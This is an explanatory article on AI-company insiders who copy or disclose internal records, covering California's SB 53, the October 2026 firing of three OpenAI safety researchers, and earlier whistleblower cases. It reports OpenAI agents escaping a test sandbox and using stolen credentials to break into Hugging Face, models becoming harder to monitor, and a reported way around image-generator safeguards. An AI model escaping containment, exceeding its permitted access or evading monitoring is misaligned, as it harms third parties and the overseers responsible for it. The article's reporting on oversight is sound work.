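# AI engineers who take or disclose internal records against company policy: professional risks, legal protection and ethics

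## What the records are, and what it means to take them outside policy

Companies that develop advanced AI models keep large internal records of how those models behave, including test results, system logs, incident reports, and messages in which staff argue over whether a model is fit for release. Outsiders see little of this. Employees sign agreements to keep it confidential, and company policies forbid copying or sharing it without approval. An employee who believes the company is ignoring or hiding a danger may want to copy or share records anyway, either to warn someone or to have proof if the company later denies the problem. Whether the law protects that employee depends on what they took, how they got it and whom they gave it to.

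The issue drew wide attention in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) credits the exit-contract episode with helping to start the push for AI whistleblower legislation.

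### What an engineer can see and a regulator cannot

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The people who run evaluations see the raw results and often test versions of a model that customers never use. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI, to measure how well its models could hack, had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks.

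Logs are bulkier, since they record each action an AI agent takes and the reasoning it writes out. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and reading the results. In that July test, the agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment with no intended route to the open internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they gave much of the reading to other AI agents.

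Incident reports are the company's own accounts of events in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. Messages and memos show what managers knew before a release and how they weighed it. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical in which a routine evaluation finds that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, then misrepresents the test results in public. Only someone who had seen the results, and perhaps the discussion around them, could tell that the public statement was misleading.

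Regulators receive much less information than a company's internal records contain. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but must keep the full version for five years. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies,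 a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it need not include the logs.

Many incidents fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical incident. The law counts an incident as critical if unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over the model leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The law leaves out deception only inside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test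 OpenAI was running, but a hacking test is not obviously a deception test. In practice, the developer is the first to decide such questions, using records that only it holds.

Europe's regulator gets more information. According to METR's summary of frontier AI laws, developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the European AI Office a safety report on each model in the highest risk class and, after a serious incident, an account of its root cause and the chain of events. Laws similar to California's take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

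External evaluators, outside bodies that a company lets examine its models or practices, come closest to an insider's view, but on the company's terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, and the scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact any non-public detail beyond the general terms of the engagement, although METR wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, but each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information.

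Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to remain a key source of information however good the government's other tools become. They point to securities trading, which is thoroughly regulated, but where the US Securities and Exchange Commission has still paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

### What company rules forbid, and why

OpenAI's (2026) public Raising Concerns Policy, issued in January, lists as misconduct improper access to systems, the "exfiltration of internal information" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media. The misconduct it lists under theft includes taking documents outside the company's IT system. Google's code of conduct allows staff to give material marked "Need to Know" or "Confidential" to an outside party only as needed and under a non-disclosure agreement. They may use the confidential information of Google's sister companies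 only with authorisation and where their work reasonably requires it.

Some of the reasons are commercial. Google's code warns that leaks can hurt product launches and wipe out a competitive advantage. Other reasons concern safety. OpenAI (2026) cited the technology's implications for US national security as grounds for keeping trade secrets confidential when it announced the policy. Signatories of the EU code have to protect their models from theft by insiders as well as outside attackers. The log of a model's escape shows how it escaped, so a copy on a home laptop could serve as instructions for an attack. Logs can also contain users' personal data. And a security team that notices a large download can't tell why the employee made it.

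Under the OpenAI policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first, and the ban on taking documents out applies "unless protected by law". The policy does not specify when the law protects taking them. To know whether the policy forbids a given copy, an employee would have to know the case law on what lawyers call self-help, which is when employees gather company documents as evidence without a court order.

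Four terms explain what is at stake for someone who guesses wrong:

- At-will employment lets an employer dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason the law does not specifically prohibit. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, describes at-will terms as standard at US technology companies. It also warns that a company's internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless it does so explicitly.
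- A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which the employee promises not to disclose company information. It usually outlasts the job.
- A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. One log can hold a trade secret and evidence of a danger on the same page.
- Retaliation is harm that an employer imposes because someone made a report. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, list dismissal, punitive transfers, reduced duties, withheld promotions and threats of any of these.

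Engineers with high pay or work visas have more to lose by breaking policy. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, about half of it in equity. They add that a foreign employee who loses the job may also lose their visa.

### Whistleblowing, leaking and theft

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone, inside or outside the company, who is in a position to act on it. The definition has to include danger in this field because conduct like that in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical may not break any clear law. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law shields the reporter from retaliation because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief, and plenty of whistleblowing does not qualify.

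Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders without permission, usually anonymously and to the press. The term applies regardless of what the information is worth. Leaking a launch date exposes no wrongdoing, but someone who gives a newspaper buried test results is leaking and, on most people's understanding, also blowing the whistle.

Ordinary professional exchange can be hard to distinguish from a breach of policy. Safety researchers discuss methods with people at other companies and send drafts out for comment, and employers often want them to, but the two sides sometimes disagree about what was normal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher dismissed by OpenAI, has said that sharing a document with outsiders after removing the sensitive parts was "totally normal" there, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.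 The company reportedly considered the document still sensitive.

Theft for a competitor can begin with the same download as whistleblowing, but the thief wants the technical content for its commercial value, while the whistleblower wants it as evidence. Espionage is the same act on behalf of a foreign state. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to rivals with impunity. Employers and courts are likely to infer a person's motive from what they took and where it went. For example, someone worried about one incident has little use for training code.

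### Four separate acts

Making a record, copying it out of the company's systems, disclosing it, and choosing who receives it are four separate acts, though people arguing about these cases tend to conflate them. "Unauthorised record-keeping" means making or keeping copies in a way company policy does not allow, whether or not anyone else sees them.

Making, taking and disclosing a record are separate acts, and each can be lawful or unlawful whatever the status of the others. An evaluator who writes up a model's escape is making a record that her job requires. If she emails the write-up to her home address, she may breach her confidentiality agreement even if nobody else reads it. She could also breach the agreement without copying anything, by describing the document to a journalist over the phone. Or she could download files she had no right to take and then give a state official a report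 that the law fully protects. She could still be liable for the download, but she would not automatically lose the protection for her report.

Legal protection can depend solely on who receives the records. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix it. The list does not include newspapers, so sending the same records to one can leave the employee unprotected.

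"Unlawful" also covers several things. Breaking a company policy can get someone fired, breaking a contract can lead to a lawsuit, and some ways of accessing or taking records are crimes. A single download might break policy, breach a contract and be a crime, or it might only break policy.

### A running example

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer in California tests models before release. She finds in the logs that a model broke out of its test environment and reached the internet. Nobody was hurt. Senior management received a summary describing the event as a configuration fault, and the release date has not changed. She believes the company is playing down the incident, but she may be wrong, since others may know things about it that she does not.

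The company pays her to report risks, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers can treat such "duty speech" as routine work and deny that it counts as whistleblowing.

She decides to keep some record of what she found. She has not yet shown it to anyone outside the company or chosen a recipient. Her belief and motive are the same in each of four variants.

In variant A, she writes private notes at home from memory, recording dates, what she saw in the logs, and who said what. She takes no company files, but her notes contain company information.

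In variant B, she sends one incident report to her personal email account. The report is the document most relevant to her concern, and she was allowed to read it at work. The company's systems will probably log the transfer.

In variant C she downloads the whole incident folder without having read all of it. It contains the report and the logs, which would let an outsider check her account against the evidence, but also details of the flaw the model exploited, colleagues' messages and files on unrelated incidents.

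In variant D, the evaluator opens an executive's mailbox to look for proof that management knew. She was given access for an earlier task and nobody removed it, so she doesn't need a trick or a stolen password. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 gave a partly similar account of leftover mailbox access. The evaluator might not copy anything from the mailbox. This variant differs from the others in how she came to see the messages, and it raises the question of whether a permission that nobody withdrew still counts as permission.

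## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this. No public evidence shows that any of them took records from the company. The disagreement is about what they told outside safety researchers, some of whom OpenAI had invited in, and about one executive's email. The case therefore raises the question of where authorised sharing ends, which anyone who works with external evaluators could face without downloading a file.

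### From the Hugging Face attack to the firings

In the July attack, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information their task required, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah complained in their opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They are not neutral, since between them they have worked at a frontier lab and helped AI whistleblowers. MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, announced a coalition's call for an independent government investigation.

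METR carried out the outside examination that went ahead that summer, joined by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and published its report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation for OpenAI. Critics thought METR had too little time, at six days, and too little access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea and promised to expand what they could see. At the end of the month the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord under which AI companies would each work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and the two co-authors say the firings came two days later.

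A separate dispute had started on 1 September, when the news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model. Astra reportedly used a design that improved performance but left less of the model's reasoning visible. Today's models write out much of their reasoning as text, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and safety teams read it to catch bad plans early. Before joining OpenAI, all three researchers had started a cross-industry position paper on keeping models' reasoning readable, a property researchers call monitorability.

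OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to trace the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from late October. During September the security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had been writing to an outside safety researcher, reportedly with disappearing messages turned on. The company suspected the three of passing on details of its internal model designs. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) identifies the suspected recipient as Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time.

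OpenAI fired the three researchers on 1 October, and the Wall Street Journal reported it the same day. A week later the three published a four-page letter, and each posted a short account on X. OpenAI replied with a public statement on 9 October. The details about phones and Signal came out two weeks after that, so most of the early argument took place without them.

### The researchers' accounts

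The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, went to three bodies responsible for safety at the company: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers wrote that they were not The Information's source and did not know who was. In support of this, they said the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor.

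That is a fair point about motive, but it applies only to the suspicion about the press. A researcher who would never go to a journalist might still say too much to a colleague at another safety group. The three wrote more generally that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs", and did not mention Signal or Greenblatt. Apart from these joint denials, their accounts differ a good deal.

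Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and was helping investigate why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He says he was in a meeting with the head of safety when he learned that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them, or gave him anything in writing.

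Korbak's defence depends on how settled the rules were that summer. The three wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. If he broke a written rule about what he could share with METR, being the official contact is not much of an excuse, but if managers were still working out the rules, it is hard to see how he could have known what he was allowed to share. The relevant policies, with their dates, would largely settle this.

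**Balesni** says he was trying to arrange commitments among AI companies to keep their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. He says he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he says he never shared any.

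Balesni accepts that he shared materials but disputes that they were still secret when he did. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI was similar. Both sides in such a dispute can agree on which document was shared and still disagree about whether it had been edited enough. Balesni's support from senior people helps him, though perhaps less than it seems to, because an executive can back a project without seeing or approving everything that goes to outsiders. The key question is whether anyone with the authority to clear those materials did so, and he has not publicly named such a person.

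**Wang** was a programme manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says the company told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use the mailbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove her access, which she could not do herself, but IT did not remove it. Her mail program combined the two inboxes without marking which was which. By her account, she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

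The evaluator in variant D also has leftover access to a mailbox, but she opens it deliberately to look for proof, while Wang describes a mistake that she reported at once. Wang's account should be the easiest of the three to check, because a mail system normally records which messages someone opened and an IT department keeps the requests it receives. If those records support her account, that one click would be a very weak reason to fire anyone. But OpenAI has said that all three broke its rules more than once, so the click may not be its only reason for firing her.

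All three think the stated reasons are a cover. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and said OpenAI had punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. OpenAI gave vague oral reasons and removed the three abruptly, as one would expect if it wanted to hide its motive, but it might have done the same if it had found a real leak. Some evidence also suggests that being outspoken was not enough to get someone fired. By the three's own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wang coined the term "pacing", which makes her more prominent than most of the signatories, but her views were common at the company.

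The firings could still frighten employees, whatever the motive was. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a month earlier. They have given no names or examples, and such fear is hard to measure from outside. But an employee who knows that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, and does not know what he did wrong, has good reason to talk to METR less.

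### OpenAI's case

OpenAI has given the same basic account since the first day. It first said, as Forlini reported, that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

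The company also gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. In the same memo, the leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, and so must already have known what they were. The three had asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety groups.

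There is a reasonable case for the company, although it has published little of its evidence. Repeated violations are much harder to attribute to a misunderstanding than a single one. OpenAI had also set limits on what METR could examine and publish. A staff member who informally told the investigators more than those limits allowed would have made a decision that belonged to the company, however good the reason. Model designs would also be valuable to a competitor. Greenblatt was a safety researcher, not a rival, but OpenAI cannot control who sees a design once it has been shared in a private chat.

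Free Press Journal reported that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room used by executives, but did not connect the three researchers with that case.

The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than they may look. Many people use the setting out of habit, and writing to Greenblatt was not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, since he worked for an organisation that OpenAI had itself let in to examine records. The messages would still worry any security team, because the company can no longer read what the researchers sent. The setting also hurts the researchers now, because if the chats were innocent, the messages that would have shown it may be gone.

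Some of OpenAI's statements also seem inconsistent with what the researchers say they were told. Forlini noted that the company did not link the firings to contact with METR, yet Korbak says this was the only reason anyone gave him. OpenAI also told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the misconduct "went beyond" the evaluator work, which seems to imply that this work was at least part of it. A manager may have explained the reasons badly in a tense meeting, or the company may have broadened them once the dismissals became news. Korbak says he never received a written notice of dismissal, which would have prevented the confusion.

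An employer can have ordinary reasons for keeping quiet about a dismissal, since details could expose the secrets it is trying to protect or be used against it if the former employees sued. OpenAI has not publicly given either reason. In their letter, the three researchers asked the company, among other things, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without discussing anyone's conduct, and it should be easy if its policies were already clear.

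### The missing evidence

The documents or messages that OpenAI objects to are not public, nor are any written grounds for the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly named the recipient. Greenblatt's name comes from press reports about what the company suspected.

Even the subject of the information is uncertain. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Free Press Journal, The Wall Street Journal's account is about model designs. Infrastructure usually means the computing systems a company uses to train and run its models, while a model design is the structure of the model itself. Both reports could be right, or someone may have used "architecture" loosely.

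The difference matters for judging what the three did. A design that hides a model's reasoning is a safety issue as well as a trade secret, but the general worry was already public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called monitorability "fragile", and Koch and the co-authors point out that OpenAI's own paper on Astra described the model as harder to monitor, so outsiders could already discuss the problem without knowing how the design worked. Details of computing systems seem less relevant to safety, but sandboxes are part of those systems, and the July attack began when agents escaped from one. Nolan cautioned that nothing clearly ties what the three allegedly shared to the summer's incidents.

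Of the four acts under discussion, this dispute is mostly about disclosure and the choice of recipient. Balesni's edited materials were presumably copies of something, but he says he shared them as part of a project his superiors knew about. Nobody has publicly accused him or the others of building a private archive. If anything, using chats that delete themselves is the opposite of unauthorised record-keeping. For Wang, the issue is access, which she says she had tried to give up.

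"Whistleblower" may not be the right word for the researchers. They say they did their jobs and shared nothing confidential, and they do not claim to have exposed hidden wrongdoing. OpenAI says they broke information rules, and has not said what they were trying to achieve. They would be whistleblowers only if they had knowingly told an outsider about a danger that the company was concealing, and neither side describes it that way. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, but he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers until more was known.

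### The response in Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the reported firings outrageous, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", and promised to demand answers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's talk of slowing down for safety with the dismissal of people hired to provide it.

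Casar followed with a formal letter on 29 October, backed by twenty House Democrats. Constantin reported that it contained 11 sets of questions, with answers requested by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a firing offence. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. In calling the three "apparent whistleblowers", the lawmakers assumed much of what their questions were meant to find out.

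The lawmakers' letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied on 31 August to an earlier letter from Casar about the attack. Constantin's account does not connect the two employees with the three dismissed researchers, but their case shows better than the firings why outsiders might need an insider's records.

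The lawmakers also urged OpenAI to keep its most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. They said the company had paused those models' training, testing and tool use.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the letter in public, and it had no legal duty to, since a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply. In the same week as the firings, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served OpenAI with a subpoena, which can compel one, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. As Nolan described them, neither inquiry was about the dismissals. No lawsuit by the three appears to have become public, and no court or agency appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI fired them lawfully.

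## What happened to other AI engineers who disclosed or documented risks

Other people had left AI companies after disputes about safety or secrecy before the three OpenAI researchers did. Most of those whose cases are public are not reported to have taken large collections of records. They complained to a manager, wrote to officials or spoke up after resigning, and several lost their jobs anyway. The two biggest sets of leaked records came from Tesla and Facebook, which were not frontier developers at the time. Those two cases still best show what a large leak can achieve and what happens to the person who took the documents.

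| Person and company | What they disclosed | To whom | Records taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Kim, xAI | Weak safeguards on the chatbot Grok | Managers | None reported | xAI dismissed him in September 2025; he sued in June 2026 |
| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI | Robots able to fracture a skull | Top executives | None reported | Figure dismissed him within days; he sued in November 2025 |
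| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Security gaps; a planning document | The board; outside researchers | One edited document | OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Harmful output from image generators | Both companies, Congress, a federal regulator | None reported | Microsoft's lawyers made him delete a post |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Messages about a colleague's treatment | Outside accounts, according to Google | Thousands of files, according to Google | Google dismissed her in 2021 |
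| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Customer complaints and other internal files | A newspaper and authorities | About 100 gigabytes | Tesla took him to court |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Internal research on harm to users | A federal regulator, Congress, the press | Tens of thousands of pages | She had already left; Facebook did not sue |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Loss of confidence in the company; its exit terms | The public | None beyond his own exit papers | He kept his equity |
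| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | A general warning about the AI race | The public | None reported | He had already resigned |

### Complaints to managers

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and later led work on the research tools behind its chatbot, Grok. He says he kept warning managers that the company was moving too fast and testing too little. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), he accuses his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, of trying to avoid safety tests that the EU required for the model Grok Code 1. He also alleges that Ba would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse. Kim planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba met with him before then and fired him without clearly explaining why.

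Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he is seeking damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He doesn't blame Musk, who he says expected proper safety testing, but accuses Ba of flouting Musk's directions. His lawyers wrote that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, so an employee who only called a model dangerous may not be protected. This is probably why Kim's lawyers emphasized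 unlawful acts.

In October, Kim repeated his claims before the New York City Council, which had subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit after it failed to respond to requests to appear. He said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported that a SpaceX government relations manager told the council she did not know about his firing. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying under oath. A government relations manager might well not know about one engineer's dismissal a year earlier, although his lawsuit had been public for four months when she testified.

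xAI and SpaceX did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the suit in June, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Some later events fit Kim's general complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) noted the global uproar over people using Grok to undress others in photographs, which came before he sued. But a product can have poor safeguards and its maker can still have had an unrelated reason for dismissing the person who complained about them.

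Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots. He sued it in federal court on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported his claim that the company rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly. Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot and measured blows at twenty times the threshold of pain. He estimated their force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

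Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* recounts some of Gruendel's other allegations, about how the company treated safety work. Gruendel had shown investors a safety plan, which he says the chief engineer then gutted. He says the same engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked, and that the chief executive cut back their weekly safety meetings until they were quarterly. When Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for staff to report injuries and near misses, some employees came to him directly instead. He took his concerns about the robot's strength to both executives in September 2025, and Figure dismissed him days later.

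Figure seems to have changed its explanation for firing Gruendel. He says the company told him it was because of a "change in business direction" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). After he sued, a spokesperson said Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. These explanations are hard to reconcile, though a manager may simply have been vague. No ruling appears to be public.

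Neither man needed to take files in order to sue, because a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents. That only helps if the documents survive and the plaintiff knows what to ask for. Gruendel ran the tests himself, so he knows what records should exist. Those records may matter more now than when he sued. In September 2026 Figure melted down most of its old Figure 02 robots to protect details of the hardware, which would make his measurements harder to repeat.

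A third dispute about an internal warning involves an OpenAI safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, write that OpenAI fired her in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her warnings and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone which account is right.

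### Disclosures to outside researchers and officials

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He described his dismissal on a podcast in June 2024, and thezvi summarised his account in *OpenAI #8*, warning that it was only his side of the story. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. By his account, he shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so.

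Aschenbrenner says OpenAI later searched his communications and found the brainstorming document he had edited and shared with outside researchers about six months before. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) in 2027 or 2028. He says the team had already stated this timeline in public. OpenAI also objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy and called him unforthcoming because he could not remember whom he had sent the document to.

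Aschenbrenner's memo went to the board, while his planning document went to outside researchers. A board is supposed to oversee the company, so taking a security problem to it keeps the matter internal. Outside researchers have no such role. His dismissal is a confidentiality case if the planning document was the reason, but it looks much more like retaliation if the real reason was the memo. Aschenbrenner says he was told that he would have received only a warning if he had not written the memo. That would be unusually direct evidence of motive, but it depends on his word. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

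In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, reported what he said was a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft also used in its products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, but deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. Both companies said his technique did not get past their safety systems.

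In March, while still working at Microsoft, he wrote again, this time to the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. He said Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image tool, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests. CNBC reported soon afterwards that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he complained about.

Anyone with access to the tool could enter the same prompts Jones used and see the results, so he could prove much of his point without a confidential document. Many safety staff lack that advantage. In the running example, the evaluator's evidence is a log of something a model did once, inside the company, and nobody outside can repeat it.

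### Records taken in bulk

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who worked on political misinformation and related harms. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, much of it by photographing her screen. Ordinary staff could read most of it. With help from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm, she sent complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that Facebook had misled investors. She also gave documents to Congress and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them that September. In October she revealed her identity on television and testified to the Senate.

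The best-known document Haugen disclosed was a slide reporting that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected, fairly, that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and it published its own annotated copy of the research. Because the slide was public, people could argue about what it meant rather than whether it existed, as they would have if Haugen had only described it from memory.

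Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram that autumn. State attorneys general opened an investigation, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to young users. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without her, because several states had already objected to the children's app.

Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla service technician in Norway who did not build the company's driver-assistance software, took a larger and much messier collection of files. He has said that Tesla harassed and finally dismissed him after he complained about workplace safety, and that simple searches in an internal system let him open files far outside his job. The German newspaper Handelsblatt received about 100 gigabytes of material and began publishing the "Tesla Files" in May 2023.

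Handelsblatt counted more than 2,400 customer complaints about cars accelerating by themselves and more than 1,500 about braking, including cars that braked hard for no reason. Thousands of reports from several countries are harder to dismiss than a single report from a driver who may have pressed the wrong pedal, though a complaint is still not proof of a defect. Only someone with the company's whole database could count the complaints. This is the best argument for taking records in bulk, because sometimes the evidence is a pattern that no single document shows.

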